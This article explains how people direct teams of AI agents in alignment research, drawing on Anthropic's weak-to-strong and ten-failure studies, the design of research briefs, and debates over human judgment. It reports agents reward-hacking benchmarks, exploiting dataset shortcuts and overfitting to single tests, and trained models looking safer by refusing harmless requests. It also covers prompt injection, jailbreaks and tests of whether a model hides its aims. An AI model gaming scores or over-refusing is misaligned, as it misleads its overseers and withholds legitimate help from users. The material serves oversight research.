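# Directing teams of AI agents in alignment research: the division of labor and how many workstreams one person can steer

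## What the arrangement is and who proposes it

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out when they do not. Much of it is experimental. A researcher might ask whether a language model lies when a lie would please the user, write test conversations that would expose the lying, retrain the model with a method that should stop it, and run the tests again. Getting an answer also takes days or weeks of writing code, preparing data, launching training runs, reading transcripts, and fixing whatever breaks.

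AI systems now do a large part of that in-between work. Alignment researchers use "agent" to mean an AI system that writes code, runs experiments and reports on its own for long stretches. *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, lists the work that Anthropic's Claude models took over during 2025. Claude was writing almost all research code, which people had mostly written by hand at the start of that year. It ran standard procedures mostly unaided, such as evaluating a model or fine-tuning it on examples. It did most of the reading of transcripts and conducted audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. It had also passed the research brainstorming interview of Anthropic's alignment team. Leike is describing his employer's product and gives few figures, but he is reporting daily practice rather than making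 a forecast.

Some alignment researchers want to make it regular practice to divide the work between a human director and a team of AI agents. The director, also a researcher, chooses the question, defines what counts as success and decides at the end which results to believe. The agents write the code, run the experiments and draft the analyses.

A director's work is divided into workstreams. A workstream is one research question that one or more agents pursue, so the number of workstreams can be very different from the number of agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine agents working in parallel at Anthropic, each with its own computing environment and its own vague hint about where to start. All nine belonged to one workstream because they worked on the same question, how to train a strong model when only a weaker model supplies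 the training labels. One score measured them all, so the people in charge had one question to keep in mind and one measure to defend. Someone who runs three agents on three unrelated questions has a third as many agents but three times as many workstreams, and has to recall a different set of hypotheses and pitfalls each time an agent reports. A tenth agent on the first project would mostly use computer time, while a fourth question on the second would take the director's attention. A budget therefore shows how many agents a director can afford, but not how many workstreams the director can steer well or what will use up their attention first.

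Wen and colleagues call their task outcome-gradable, meaning that a score can measure success without a person judging each result. Their score ran from 0, when the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, when it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Other questions in the field have no such score. To test whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, researchers must first decide what pretending would look like and what evidence would reveal it. Most of the disagreement about the arrangement is over how much alignment research can be scored automatically and how much depends on this kind of judgment.

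### From the 2023 plan to the present proposals

The idea was proposed before agents were able to carry it out. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, announced a team that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work and align systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured at the time of the announcement.

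Much of the plan concerned vetting the automated researcher, which might be untrustworthy. Other AI systems would help grade work that people find hard to judge. Automated searches would look for bad behavior and for suspicious structure inside the model. The team would also train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 and said that the last step would be to ask the automated researcher to figure out how to align superintelligence. People would build and check the automated researcher, which would do much of what a director does now.

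The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, and reassigned the remaining staff. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it never received anything close to the promised share and that executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. One of them said OpenAI never settled whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or a little at first and most of it at the end. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike wrote publicly on leaving that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had at times struggled for computing power, which is consistent with what they said. By these accounts, the plan broke down over resources and priorities before anyone could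 test its technical premise.

Members of the OpenAI team took the idea elsewhere. Fortune (2024) named Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the researchers who left OpenAI after Leike. Both men, along with Wen and Qiu, co-wrote the 2026 study, which takes up a problem the OpenAI team had worked on.

The current proposal is narrower than the 2023 plan. Wen and colleagues argue that their field has far more exciting directions than researchers, and that giving agents the well-specified problems would free people for the "vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". Agents are also far easier to multiply than researchers, and Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of them could in principle compress months of human work into hours. As a result, they expect the bottleneck to shift from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations, which means finding metrics that agents can improve without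 merely overfitting to one dataset.

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), named after its term for these agents, Anthropic says that it picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" for the study, that most alignment problems are less neat, and that human oversight "remains essential". It also suggests that agents lacking research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying, might make up for it by running so many cheap experiments that they find by chance what a researcher with better taste would have picked. By August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had applied the method to ten kinds of misbehavior that benchmarks can score. Outside Anthropic, a member of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued in a personal post, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, that using AI for safety work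 should already be a priority and is not months or years away.

How widely the argument applies depends on how much of the field researchers can make outcome-gradable, and Leike thinks they can do a good deal. *Alignment is not solved* points out that several areas already have a number to improve. For instance, automated audits measure how well a finished model behaves, and automated attacks measure how well safeguards hold against a possibly hostile model. For other areas, he suggests that researchers could write a scoring rubric, let agents optimize against it, and repair it until the agents can no longer cheat it easily. He also reports that his colleagues spend only a very small fraction of their alignment research time on decisions of taste. He adds that in an informal poll around November 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their headcount to keep their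 AI assistants and coding tools.

A small fraction of the time can still limit how many projects one person can direct. Suppose judgment takes a share *s* of the hours a project needs, and agents do all the rest without needing any of the director's attention. The director can then finish at most 1/*s* times as many projects as before, because at that point judgment fills the whole day. That is ten times as many if *s* is 10 percent and four times as many if *s* is 25 percent. Leike gives no figure for *s*, so both percentages are illustrations, and they are optimistic because someone also has to check the agents' work.

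### Africa's case for paying for judgment

David Demitri Africa starts from that remaining share in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), which sets out the assumptions behind his own team's strategy. He names five properties that decide how soon AI takes over a research task: how easily a person can verify the output, how well the task is specified, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields the task combines. These properties tend to go together, and he uses them to sort research into four kinds of work.

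| Kind of work | An example from alignment | Africa's expectation in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Nearly full automation of most such tasks within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for flattery or for hidden messages | Agents could take over open-ended empirical work by mid-2027, though not a full research cycle |
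| Formalization | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to write a valid test for it | Perhaps a doubling of productivity from using AI as a sparring partner; no step change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgment | Deciding which threats the field should work on | Probably the last to go |

Africa's forecast for execution relies on time horizons published by the evaluation organization METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Africa assumed a current horizon of 14.5 hours that doubles every 129 days. After a year, that gives 14.5 × 2^(365/129), or about 100 hours, which he writes as four to five days. If the horizon doubles only about every seven months, as in the older trend, he gets about two and a half days. He notes that a colleague thought 14.5 hours was too high. METR has since said in *Task-Completion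 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so they cannot show which doubling time is right.

The more consequential claim is that execution was never the main constraint. Africa writes that his team says explicitly, in three of its five research agendas, that it has not found the right precise questions. AI can propose twenty formalizations of a worry, but someone still has to recognize the one that captures it. If so, easier execution makes choosing a good question more valuable, because each choice, good or bad, now sets far more work in motion.

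He therefore recommends that funders stop paying for implementation capacity and instead support open-ended technical work and formalization. He says his own team should concentrate on formalization and strategy, and build tools to handle execution. He also thinks, with low confidence, that the field should hire many people with good taste.

His evidence is stronger for execution, where he has benchmarks and reports from AI companies, than for formalization. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalization "thin" and asks readers to tell him of any good benchmark, so that claim rests on his team's experience and on conversations with other researchers. He says his view would no longer hold if new ways to check claims about alignment turned formalization into ordinary technical work, or if taste proved to be a by-product of better general reasoning, in which case taste could arrive all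 at once.

Leike and Africa disagree less about the facts than their emphasis suggests. Judgment can take up little of the working week today and still be what limits the field, if researchers have been waiting for good questions all along. They do differ over remedies. Leike would have models try many things and filter the results, while Africa doubts that filtering works when nobody has yet written down what a good result is.

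### Leaving the loop or guiding it

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later headed AI at Tesla, would give the director much less to do. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes the experiment behind his view. In March 2026 Karpathy used a system he calls autoresearch to have a single coding agent improve the training of a small language model. The agent could modify one file, had one metric to improve, and had a fixed time limit for each experiment. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried the system on company data and reported a 19 percent gain from 37 experiments overnight.

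Karpathy drew a general rule from this: agents can take over any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has an efficient stand-in. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he thinks so because an agent found adjustments in one night that he had overlooked in months of tuning the training setup by hand. Some of these adjustments interact in ways a person easily misses. He says researchers at the big laboratories trust their intuition too much, and his advice is to "remove yourself as the bottleneck" and stop waiting by the screen to type the next instruction.

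Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search methods that companies such as Google and Microsoft had used for years to tune models. He answered that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. Both AutoML and autoresearch need a person to supply the metric. Karpathy also wrote the text file that told his agent what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop. Under his advice to leave the loop, the director makes those decisions before the run starts.

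Karpathy limits the rule to work with objective measures and says of the rest, "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse." Wen and colleagues agree with that limit. Alignment research has a further difficulty even where it has a metric. Training time is very nearly what Karpathy wanted to reduce, but a benchmark for honesty is only a proxy for honesty. Anthropic's agents found several ways to raise their score without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

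Proponents of what they call human-guided agentic research object to treating people as reviewers who come in after the agents have finished. Someone who sees only the final output cannot redirect the work, and a company that regards human review as a bottleneck always has a reason to remove it. The proponents' argument depends on a distinction between research with a defined goal and research with only a general direction. When there is a defined goal, a test can show whether the agents have reached it and sometimes how far off they are. A researcher following a hunch, such as a sense that some result looks wrong, has no such test. The inquiry branches, there is no clear sign when it has gone off course, and one unnoticed early error can invalidate every branch that depends on it. Someone must also compare the branches and abandon most of them, which is where taste matters most.

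So the proponents call for research into the steering itself: how to show a person accurately which decisions an agent made and which paths it left unexplored, how to let that person intervene at the decisions that matter, and whether a tool helps the researchers who use it. So far they have more questions than findings, and their evidence is mostly testimony that researchers already struggle to manage a handful of agents and miss cases of reward hacking. Skeptics answer that tools built around the failings of present models quickly become outdated, and that agents with good taste would need no special tools. The proponents reply that nobody would hire even an excellent human researcher and then leave the work unchecked for months. That is a fair argument for checking on agents, but it does not settle how often to check, or whether guiding agents during a run works better than specifying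 the task carefully beforehand. The proponents also want to look inside runs because they worry that automated alignment work could convince people that AI systems are safe when they are not.

### Where future directors come from

All these proposals except Karpathy's depend heavily on people with good judgment, and by most accounts such people acquired it by doing the work that the proposals would hand to agents. A March 2026 essay, *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, illustrates this with an imagined astrophysics professor who gives each of two new PhD students a well-defined project that is known to be solvable. Each project would take the professor a month or two and will take the student about a year. The professor accepts the delay because "The project isn't the deliverable." Wen and colleagues would give this kind of project to agents, so the professor would have the result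 without the wait, but the student would lose the training. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* explains that students learn through apprenticeship to recognize a good question and the right methods for pursuing it, which is the director's part of the job.

Funding could speed the change. *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026) warns that far cheaper credits for running agents on commercial platforms might soon replace PhD fellowships. Africa's funding advice tends toward a similar shift, at least for positions that are mainly execution, but he does not say who would train the next people with taste.

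MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that organizations lack senior people who can supervise juniors, and that automation makes the shortage worse by raising the standard a newcomer has to meet. Ryan Kidd of MATS, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, distinguishes "Connectors", who define new research agendas, from "Iterators", who develop them through experiments. Employers have wanted Iterators most, but Kidd sees that starting to change as coding agents improve. If junior researchers usually learn to define agendas by first working on someone else's, entry-level work is shrinking just as demand rises for the people it trains. The interviews record what employers believe, so they cannot show how researchers learn judgment.

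Software engineers have met the same problem and offer two replies. In *Earning taste and judgment*, Osmani (2026) says he owes almost all of his taste to thousands of repetitions of routine work that agents now do, so juniors must deliberately seek out ways to develop taste. That is sensible advice for juniors, but it does not tell employers or funders what to pay for. Others propose pairing each junior with a senior engineer while the junior directs agents. Companies have a weak incentive to do this because they pay for the training and a competitor can then hire the junior away. This matters less to charitable and public funders of alignment research, because trainees who change employers usually stay in the field the funders want to build. These funders could pay for apprenticeships openly as training, instead of as research assistance, as they have until now.

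Nobody can yet say how large the loss would be. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, defenders of traditional training cite expert opinion and educational research, enthusiasts cite productivity figures, and neither side has direct evidence of how AI use affects the thinking of working scientists. The loss also depends on timing. Africa's forecast covers 18 months, while a doctorate takes several years. If agents acquire good judgment before today's first-year students would have, the field will have lost little by skipping the students' apprenticeship. If good judgment stays scarce for a decade, the field will run short of directors at about the time the present ones retire or move on.

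## Turning a research question into a task agents can carry out

Agents usually start work without asking what the director meant by a question, so the director has to settle the meaning in advance in a written brief. A full brief covers the behavior to study, the score, the baseline, a held-out test (an evaluation that the agents never see or optimize), limits on side effects, the compute budget and a rule for stopping. Two useful examples are Anthropic's April 2026 study of nine agents by Wen and colleagues and its August 2026 study of ten kinds of misbehavior, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

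### The weak-to-strong study

The April study is about a problem people will face if AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. A weaker supervisor makes mistakes, and a stronger system that learns from the supervisor's judgments may learn the mistakes too. Nobody can yet run this experiment with people and a system smarter than they are, so researchers use a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes the usual setup, in which one copy of the larger model trains on the small model's labels and a second copy, trained on the correct labels, sets the ceiling. The score from 0 to 1 is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

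PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 percent of test questions right, the copy trained on correct labels gets 80 percent, and the student gets 65 percent, PGR is 5/20, or 0.25.

Wen and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, small enough that each training run took under two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total and costing about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

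The 0.97 is somewhat inflated because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the score each time. They were therefore tuning against the test, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The methods' results on new kinds of data are a better guide. According to Anthropic's own account of the April study, the best method scored 0.94 on judging math answers and 0.47 on judging code, about double the human result on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on math and made performance worse on code. Even in these tests, the researchers allowed each method's settings to be retuned, though not the method itself to be changed.

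Wen and colleagues also tried one method in Anthropic's production training, on Claude Sonnet 4. Their best attempt gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's account describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method relied on the untrained model having clear preferences between replies, and those preferences were too weak on production data. They suspect they measured the preferences badly, having tried only the simplest way of asking.

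### The study of ten alignment failures

The August study started from failures that other researchers had already built benchmarks for, including deception, sycophancy (caving to what a user believes) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and five agents worked on it for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, so a run for one failure cost at most about $960, excluding GPUs.

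According to Anthropic's summary, the best method closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The leading method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then applied one of the leading methods for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted, although these were still small open models. They also ran Petri, an automated auditing tool in which a judge model scores each conversation, and the trained models behaved better on almost every failure.

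Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven failures they worked on, the best agent method scored higher than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted once and could not revise, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

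In another trial, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65 percent of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The agent was optimizing for a Petri audit and the 65 percent comes from that same audit, so the result lacks the independent test that the smaller runs had.

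### What each part of the brief prevents

The description of the behavior comes first because the other entries depend on it. "Reduce deception" could mean that the model should stop lying when a user pressures it, or that it should refuse when told to lie. Chen and colleagues treat these as different mechanisms because a fix for one may not work on the other. If the director doesn't specify which is meant, the agents will fix whichever version the benchmark contains, and the director may claim success on the other. The August brief for hallucination is more careful. It requires a model answering from a document to assert only what the source supports, keep correct answers under pressure, and stay useful. The last requirement rules out a model that avoids false claims by making none.

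Most of the design work goes into the score. If it comes from a single benchmark, agents overfit to that benchmark. Chen and colleagues tested this with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data a model is processing. Agents that saw one benchmark's score found a method that closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed −11.9 percent and 2.0 percent of the gap, making the model worse on one and barely changing it on the other. They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimizing a different benchmark. All three teams improved their scores on their own benchmarks, but almost none of the gains carried over to the others.

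For this reason the August study scores each failure on three to five benchmarks. On each one, the fraction of the gap closed is (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. The prompt-injection method shows why an ordinary mean would not do. Compare it with an imaginary method that closes 15 percent of the gap on every benchmark:

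| Method | Gap closed on each benchmark | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by optimizing one benchmark | 70.9%, −11.9%, 2.0% | 20.3% | 0 |
| Imaginary even improvement | 15%, 15%, 15% | 15% | 15% |

If the scores on the three tests were combined with an ordinary mean, the director would choose the method that made the model easier to attack on one of them. Chen and colleagues use the geometric mean and give a total of zero to any method that leaves a benchmark at or below its baseline, so the director would not choose it.

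But one faulty benchmark can lower the whole score, so Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark by hand before admitting it. They check that the labels are correct, that the benchmark differs from the others in the set, that the responses show the intended behavior and not a misunderstanding of the test, and that it runs in about half an hour. They also changed the formula for runs in which agents worked on ten failures at once, because a failure with little room to improve could reduce the whole score to zero. In those runs, they took the geometric mean over only the failures that improved, then multiplied it by the share that improved. Closing 40 percent of the gap on five of the ten failures scores 20, the same as closing 20 percent on all ten.

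All of these fractions start from a baseline, the untrained model's own score. A model that already scores above 0.9 has little left to gain, and one below 0.05 may lack the ability the test requires, so Chen and colleagues reject both cases. They also require at least 25 independently graded items, because a smaller benchmark is too noisy to separate a real gain from luck. A director also needs a second baseline, the score people can reach with existing methods. Without the 0.23 in the April study, a reader could not tell whether 0.97 meant that the agents had solved a hard problem or that the test was easy. The 0.23 came from two people working for seven days, a modest effort compared with 800 agent-hours, so the size of the gap is less informative than the evidence that the task was hard.

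The held-out test should probe the same mechanism in a different setting. Chen and colleagues used a different dataset for hallucination and a model that uses tools for prompt injection. Harder or unfamiliar questions of the same type may not be enough. In the April study, agents found shortcuts on the math and coding data, such as picking the most common answer to a problem, and methods that relied on shortcuts also scored well on the questions the researchers had set aside as out of distribution. Wen and colleagues conclude that agents' ideas need testing on entirely new datasets. A held-out test also loses its value once it influences a choice. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose among the leading methods, so they ran the final test with Petri, which had played no part in that choice.

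Agents can raise a score at the expense of anything the brief doesn't protect. The August study tests each trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 grade-school math problems and 200 prompts with checkable instructions. It rejects a method if, on any of the three tests, the 95 percent confidence interval of the trained model's score falls entirely below that of the untrained model. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but all ten passed because, with so few questions, the check detects only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Detecting drops half that size takes about four times as many questions.

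Refusing more often is a particularly easy way for a model to look safe. In one run, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. That rule was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring rejected version scored 48.0, while the best version that passed scored 21.6. Without the rule, the director would have chosen a model that looked more than twice as improved but was worse at helping people.

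The compute budget limits which methods the agents can find. The August agents had 30 minutes per attempt, and hardly any of the 1,601 methods they proposed used reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues found that approaches using it mostly failed on their small models, but they think it might work on larger ones. A tight budget is therefore reasonable for screening many ideas, but failure under one is weak evidence that a whole approach does not work.

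A brief also needs a stopping rule. The August study stopped after 48 hours or at a plateau, whichever came first. The week-long runs had no plateau rule and wasted time after finding their winning methods, 15 hours on the 32-billion-parameter model and 80 hours, with 112 unsuccessful submissions, on a 72-billion-parameter model. Long runs also make the top score less trustworthy, because the best of many noisy results includes more luck. But stopping early can lose real gains. In the sycophancy run, the best score rose from 23.3 percent after 150 methods to 26.4 percent by the end. It is uncertain whether such late gains matter outside the benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues audited a sample of methods for deception and for prompt injection, a method from the middle of the ranking achieved nearly all of the winner's improvement.

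### From "less sycophantic" to a full brief

Suppose a director wants to make a model less sycophantic. The brief below follows the August study's setup for sycophancy. It adds a requirement that the model still change its mind when the user is right, a check for that, and a numerical definition of a plateau. The number is only an example.

| Part of the brief | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behavior | The model gives the answer that the evidence supports, whatever the user believes, and revises it when the user offers a good reason. |
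| Score | Geometric mean of the gap closed on three tests: the answer and feedback parts of SycophancyEval, and the part of ELEPHANT that draws on forum posts asking "Am I the asshole?" |
| Baseline | The untrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, on each test, plus the best result a person gets from published methods. |
| Held-out test | The false-presupposition part of SYCON-Bench, where the user keeps pushing over several turns. Agents know that a hidden test exists but not which one. |
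| Side effects | Reject a method if knowledge, math or instruction-following falls significantly, or if the model stops agreeing with users who are right. |
| Method rules | No benchmark data in training, and no training answers from a stronger model. |
| Compute | Five agents, with one GPU and about 30 minutes of training per method. |
| Stopping | After 48 hours, or after 60 scored methods in a row without a new best. |

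The answer part of SycophancyEval tests whether a user's stated belief changes the model's factual answer, and the feedback part tests whether the model praises a piece of writing more when the user likes it. The forum posts test whether the model sides with the person telling the story. The director has to decide whether these three behaviors are the same failure. Siding with an upset user could be sycophancy or ordinary kindness, and someone who cares only about factual accuracy might leave that test out.

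The added check is there because a model that learns only to resist pressure may learn to contradict people by reflex. One of the human researchers in the August study raised this worry about honesty training and proposed mixing in examples where the pressure pushed toward the truth.

The August results show why the director should look beyond the total. The best sycophancy method closed 67.7 percent of the gap on the feedback test and 33.3 percent on the forum posts, but scored 26.4 percent overall. Because the total is a geometric mean of the three tests, this implies a gain of about 8 percent on factual answers (0.264³ / (0.677 × 0.333) ≈ 0.08). The director had asked for a model that keeps to the truth when a user believes something false, and that is where the model improved least. The next step would be to read the factual answers the model still gets wrong and check whether the test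 or the training is at fault before starting another run.

Extra rules can do harm too. When Chen and colleagues restricted agents to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the best score on the same three tests dropped from 26.4 to 4.5 percent. They ran each version once, but the difference is large. Convenience alone is therefore not a good enough reason for a rule. The rules against benchmark data and stronger teachers are worth keeping because a gain made by breaking them would not be the result the director wanted.

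### Whether evaluation design is now the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the bottleneck, but the bottleneck would soon shift again if agents could design good evaluations themselves. Two studies from October 2026 test whether they can.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for research skills over ten rounds. After each round, the agent saw how well other models did and read critiques by AI judges. With no human direction, it chose its own subject and produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100, too high for the benchmark to be much use in telling strong models apart. Li and colleagues then chose the subject themselves, which was whether an author's reply to a peer reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 when a person described the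 aim in one sentence, and 65.9 when a person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material. On a second subject, whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed, it scored 90.7 and 84.4 under the same two conditions.

The judges also caught faults that the scores would not have shown, including a draft whose supporting files gave away the answers. This suggests agents can help review evaluations even when they choose poor ones. But the evidence is limited. A harder test is not necessarily more valid. There was only one undirected run, and it covered a different topic, so the comparison can't separate the effect of human direction from the effect of the topic. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the judges were the same model as the builder.

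In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can build a cheap evaluation that ranks models as expensive, established benchmarks do. Each of nine agents had three hours and two budgets of $100, one for its own thinking and one for trial runs. The best evaluation put about 75 percent of model pairs in the right order. The ceiling was 91 percent, because the established benchmarks disagree with one another. A random sample of 120 public tasks, drawn using quotas that people had set for each source, ordered pairs better than four of the eight agent-built evaluations that ran to completion. Some agents' designs cut off answers, ran out of money or let a few questions dominate the score.

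Both results support the view that people are still needed to design evaluations, and the first suggests that they must specify how to measure something as well as what to measure. But the agents in the second study had reference rankings to aim at. No such ranking exists for a new alignment failure, so the director would have less to check an agent's evaluation against.

Neither Anthropic study shows that evaluation design is what limits the field. Showing that would require measuring where researchers' time goes, and neither study reports how many hours people spent steering the agents. Wen and colleagues say they put "substantial effort" into making their datasets hard to exploit, and spent "far less time" understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than it would have taken to propose them. Chen and colleagues give the time limit and hourly pay of the outside researchers who supplied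 ideas, but no figure for the people who prepared and supervised the runs.

Their rule for vetting benchmarks allows a rough estimate of the reading involved. Ten failures, each with three to five scored benchmarks and one held-out benchmark, make 40 to 60 benchmarks if each subset counts separately. At 50 examples and responses per benchmark, that is 2,000 to 3,000 items. If each takes a minute to read, which is a guess, the total is 33 to 50 hours, or three to five hours per failure. Finding the benchmarks, discarding the bad ones and writing the scoring code would add to that. Nearly all of this work comes before the agents start, so it limits how often a director can open a new workstream more than how many can run at once.

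### Questions that resist a brief

Some questions have no score that a director could trust. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Its main concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, because a reviewer's approval of that work is not evidence that it is sound.

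One task in alignment research is to infer how a very capable model would behave where its mistakes could cause serious harm. Nobody can safely put the model in that position and watch, so researchers study proxies such as honesty tests and then judge how much weight to give the results. Another task is to combine many results into one estimate of risk. If ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of misleading their readers, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion when their errors are independent, but one in ten when all the errors come from a single shared assumption that may be wrong. Agents that share a model and training data are likely to share assumptions, so agreement among their results may be weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies.

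A director can still give agents part of such a question. Supervising a system smarter than oneself is a fuzzy problem, but in the April study, Wen and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model, which gave them correct labels to score against. Agents could then work on this version of the problem. PGR does not measure whether a small model's mistakes resemble a person's, so the director has to argue that part.

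For a question such as whether a model is hiding its aims, agents could build test scenarios, run them and sort the transcripts, while the director decides what the results imply. The director would also have to examine small choices, such as one Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which an agent names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested. It would help if the brief required agents to list such choices as they make them.

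New or rare failures may have no benchmark, so the first task is to build an evaluation, which a person has to approve before any agent starts optimizing against it. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test. Failures that appear only after days of autonomous work would also need long, expensive runs, which would rule out the cheap trial and error of the August study.

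Bowkis and colleagues point out that when a hard question is divided into easier ones, someone must eventually combine the answers, and that existing methods for supervising AI on divided tasks have no good way to handle errors that the parts share. A director can at least write down before the run what conclusion a high score would justify. For the sycophancy brief, the conclusion might be that this model caves less often on these tests and on one unfamiliar test. If the director needs a stronger conclusion, the brief needs more evidence before the agents start, or the question should stay with people for now.

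## Deciding how much direction to give the agents

A brief specifies what the agents should achieve and how the director will measure it, but it can leave the method open. A director who wants a less sycophantic model could hand over the brief and add nothing. The director could also give each agent a broad research direction, such as "work on the training data" or "work on the model's internal representations". A specific idea describes one method fully enough for an agent to implement it straight away. A prescribed workflow fixes the steps that every agent follows, whatever method it is trying.

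All of these take some of the director's time before the run and rule out some things the agents might have tried. Anthropic's April and August studies together covered all four options, and their results seem at first to conflict on whether direction helps.

### Broad directions in the April study

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents on the weak-to-strong problem. Each agent in one team started with its own broad direction, while the agents in the other team chose their own. The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher score.

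The undirected agents all ended up doing much the same thing. Wen and colleagues call this entropy collapse, after the measure they used to detect it. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of method, such as self-training (the model learns from labels it produced itself), combining several models, or filtering the data. At each step they took *p*ᵢ, the share of active agents working in family *i*, and computed the Shannon entropy:

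H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

H is 0 bits if every agent works in the same family, and log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if nine agents work in nine different families. If six of the nine work on self-training and the other three each work on something different, H is about 1.4 bits. The undirected team soon crowded into a few families, including self-training, while the directed team stayed spread out. The undirected agents probably converged because they were copies of one model and mostly started with the same ideas, whereas nine people with different training would start with different ones.

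The result comes from only one team per condition. Wen and colleagues calculated the uncertainty bands around the entropy curves by resampling agents within each team, so the bands do not show how much a second team's results might have differed.

The directions were vague, and the agents succeeded in many that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. So the director only had to make the directions different, without guessing which would work. Wen and colleagues suggest that variety may substitute for research taste. That depends on having a score to pick the best answer, because without one the director has to judge among all nine.

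The agents improved much more slowly with more specific help. While developing the system, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of concrete ideas in advance for the agents to work from. The pool leaned heavily toward self-training, the same crowding as in the undirected team, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected it. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but did not work, and agents that had committed to them kept using compute on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have redirected it.

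Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow than without one. The workflow's steps were to propose an idea, plan, write the code, run a small trial, train in full, analyze and repeat. It failed when an idea rested on an untested hypothesis, because agents following the steps went on to full training anyway. Agents without the workflow first ran a small experiment on the hypothesis and trained in full only if it held up. Wen and colleagues draw both findings from their development logs and say they did not validate them at full scale, so the findings are weaker evidence than the comparison of the two teams.

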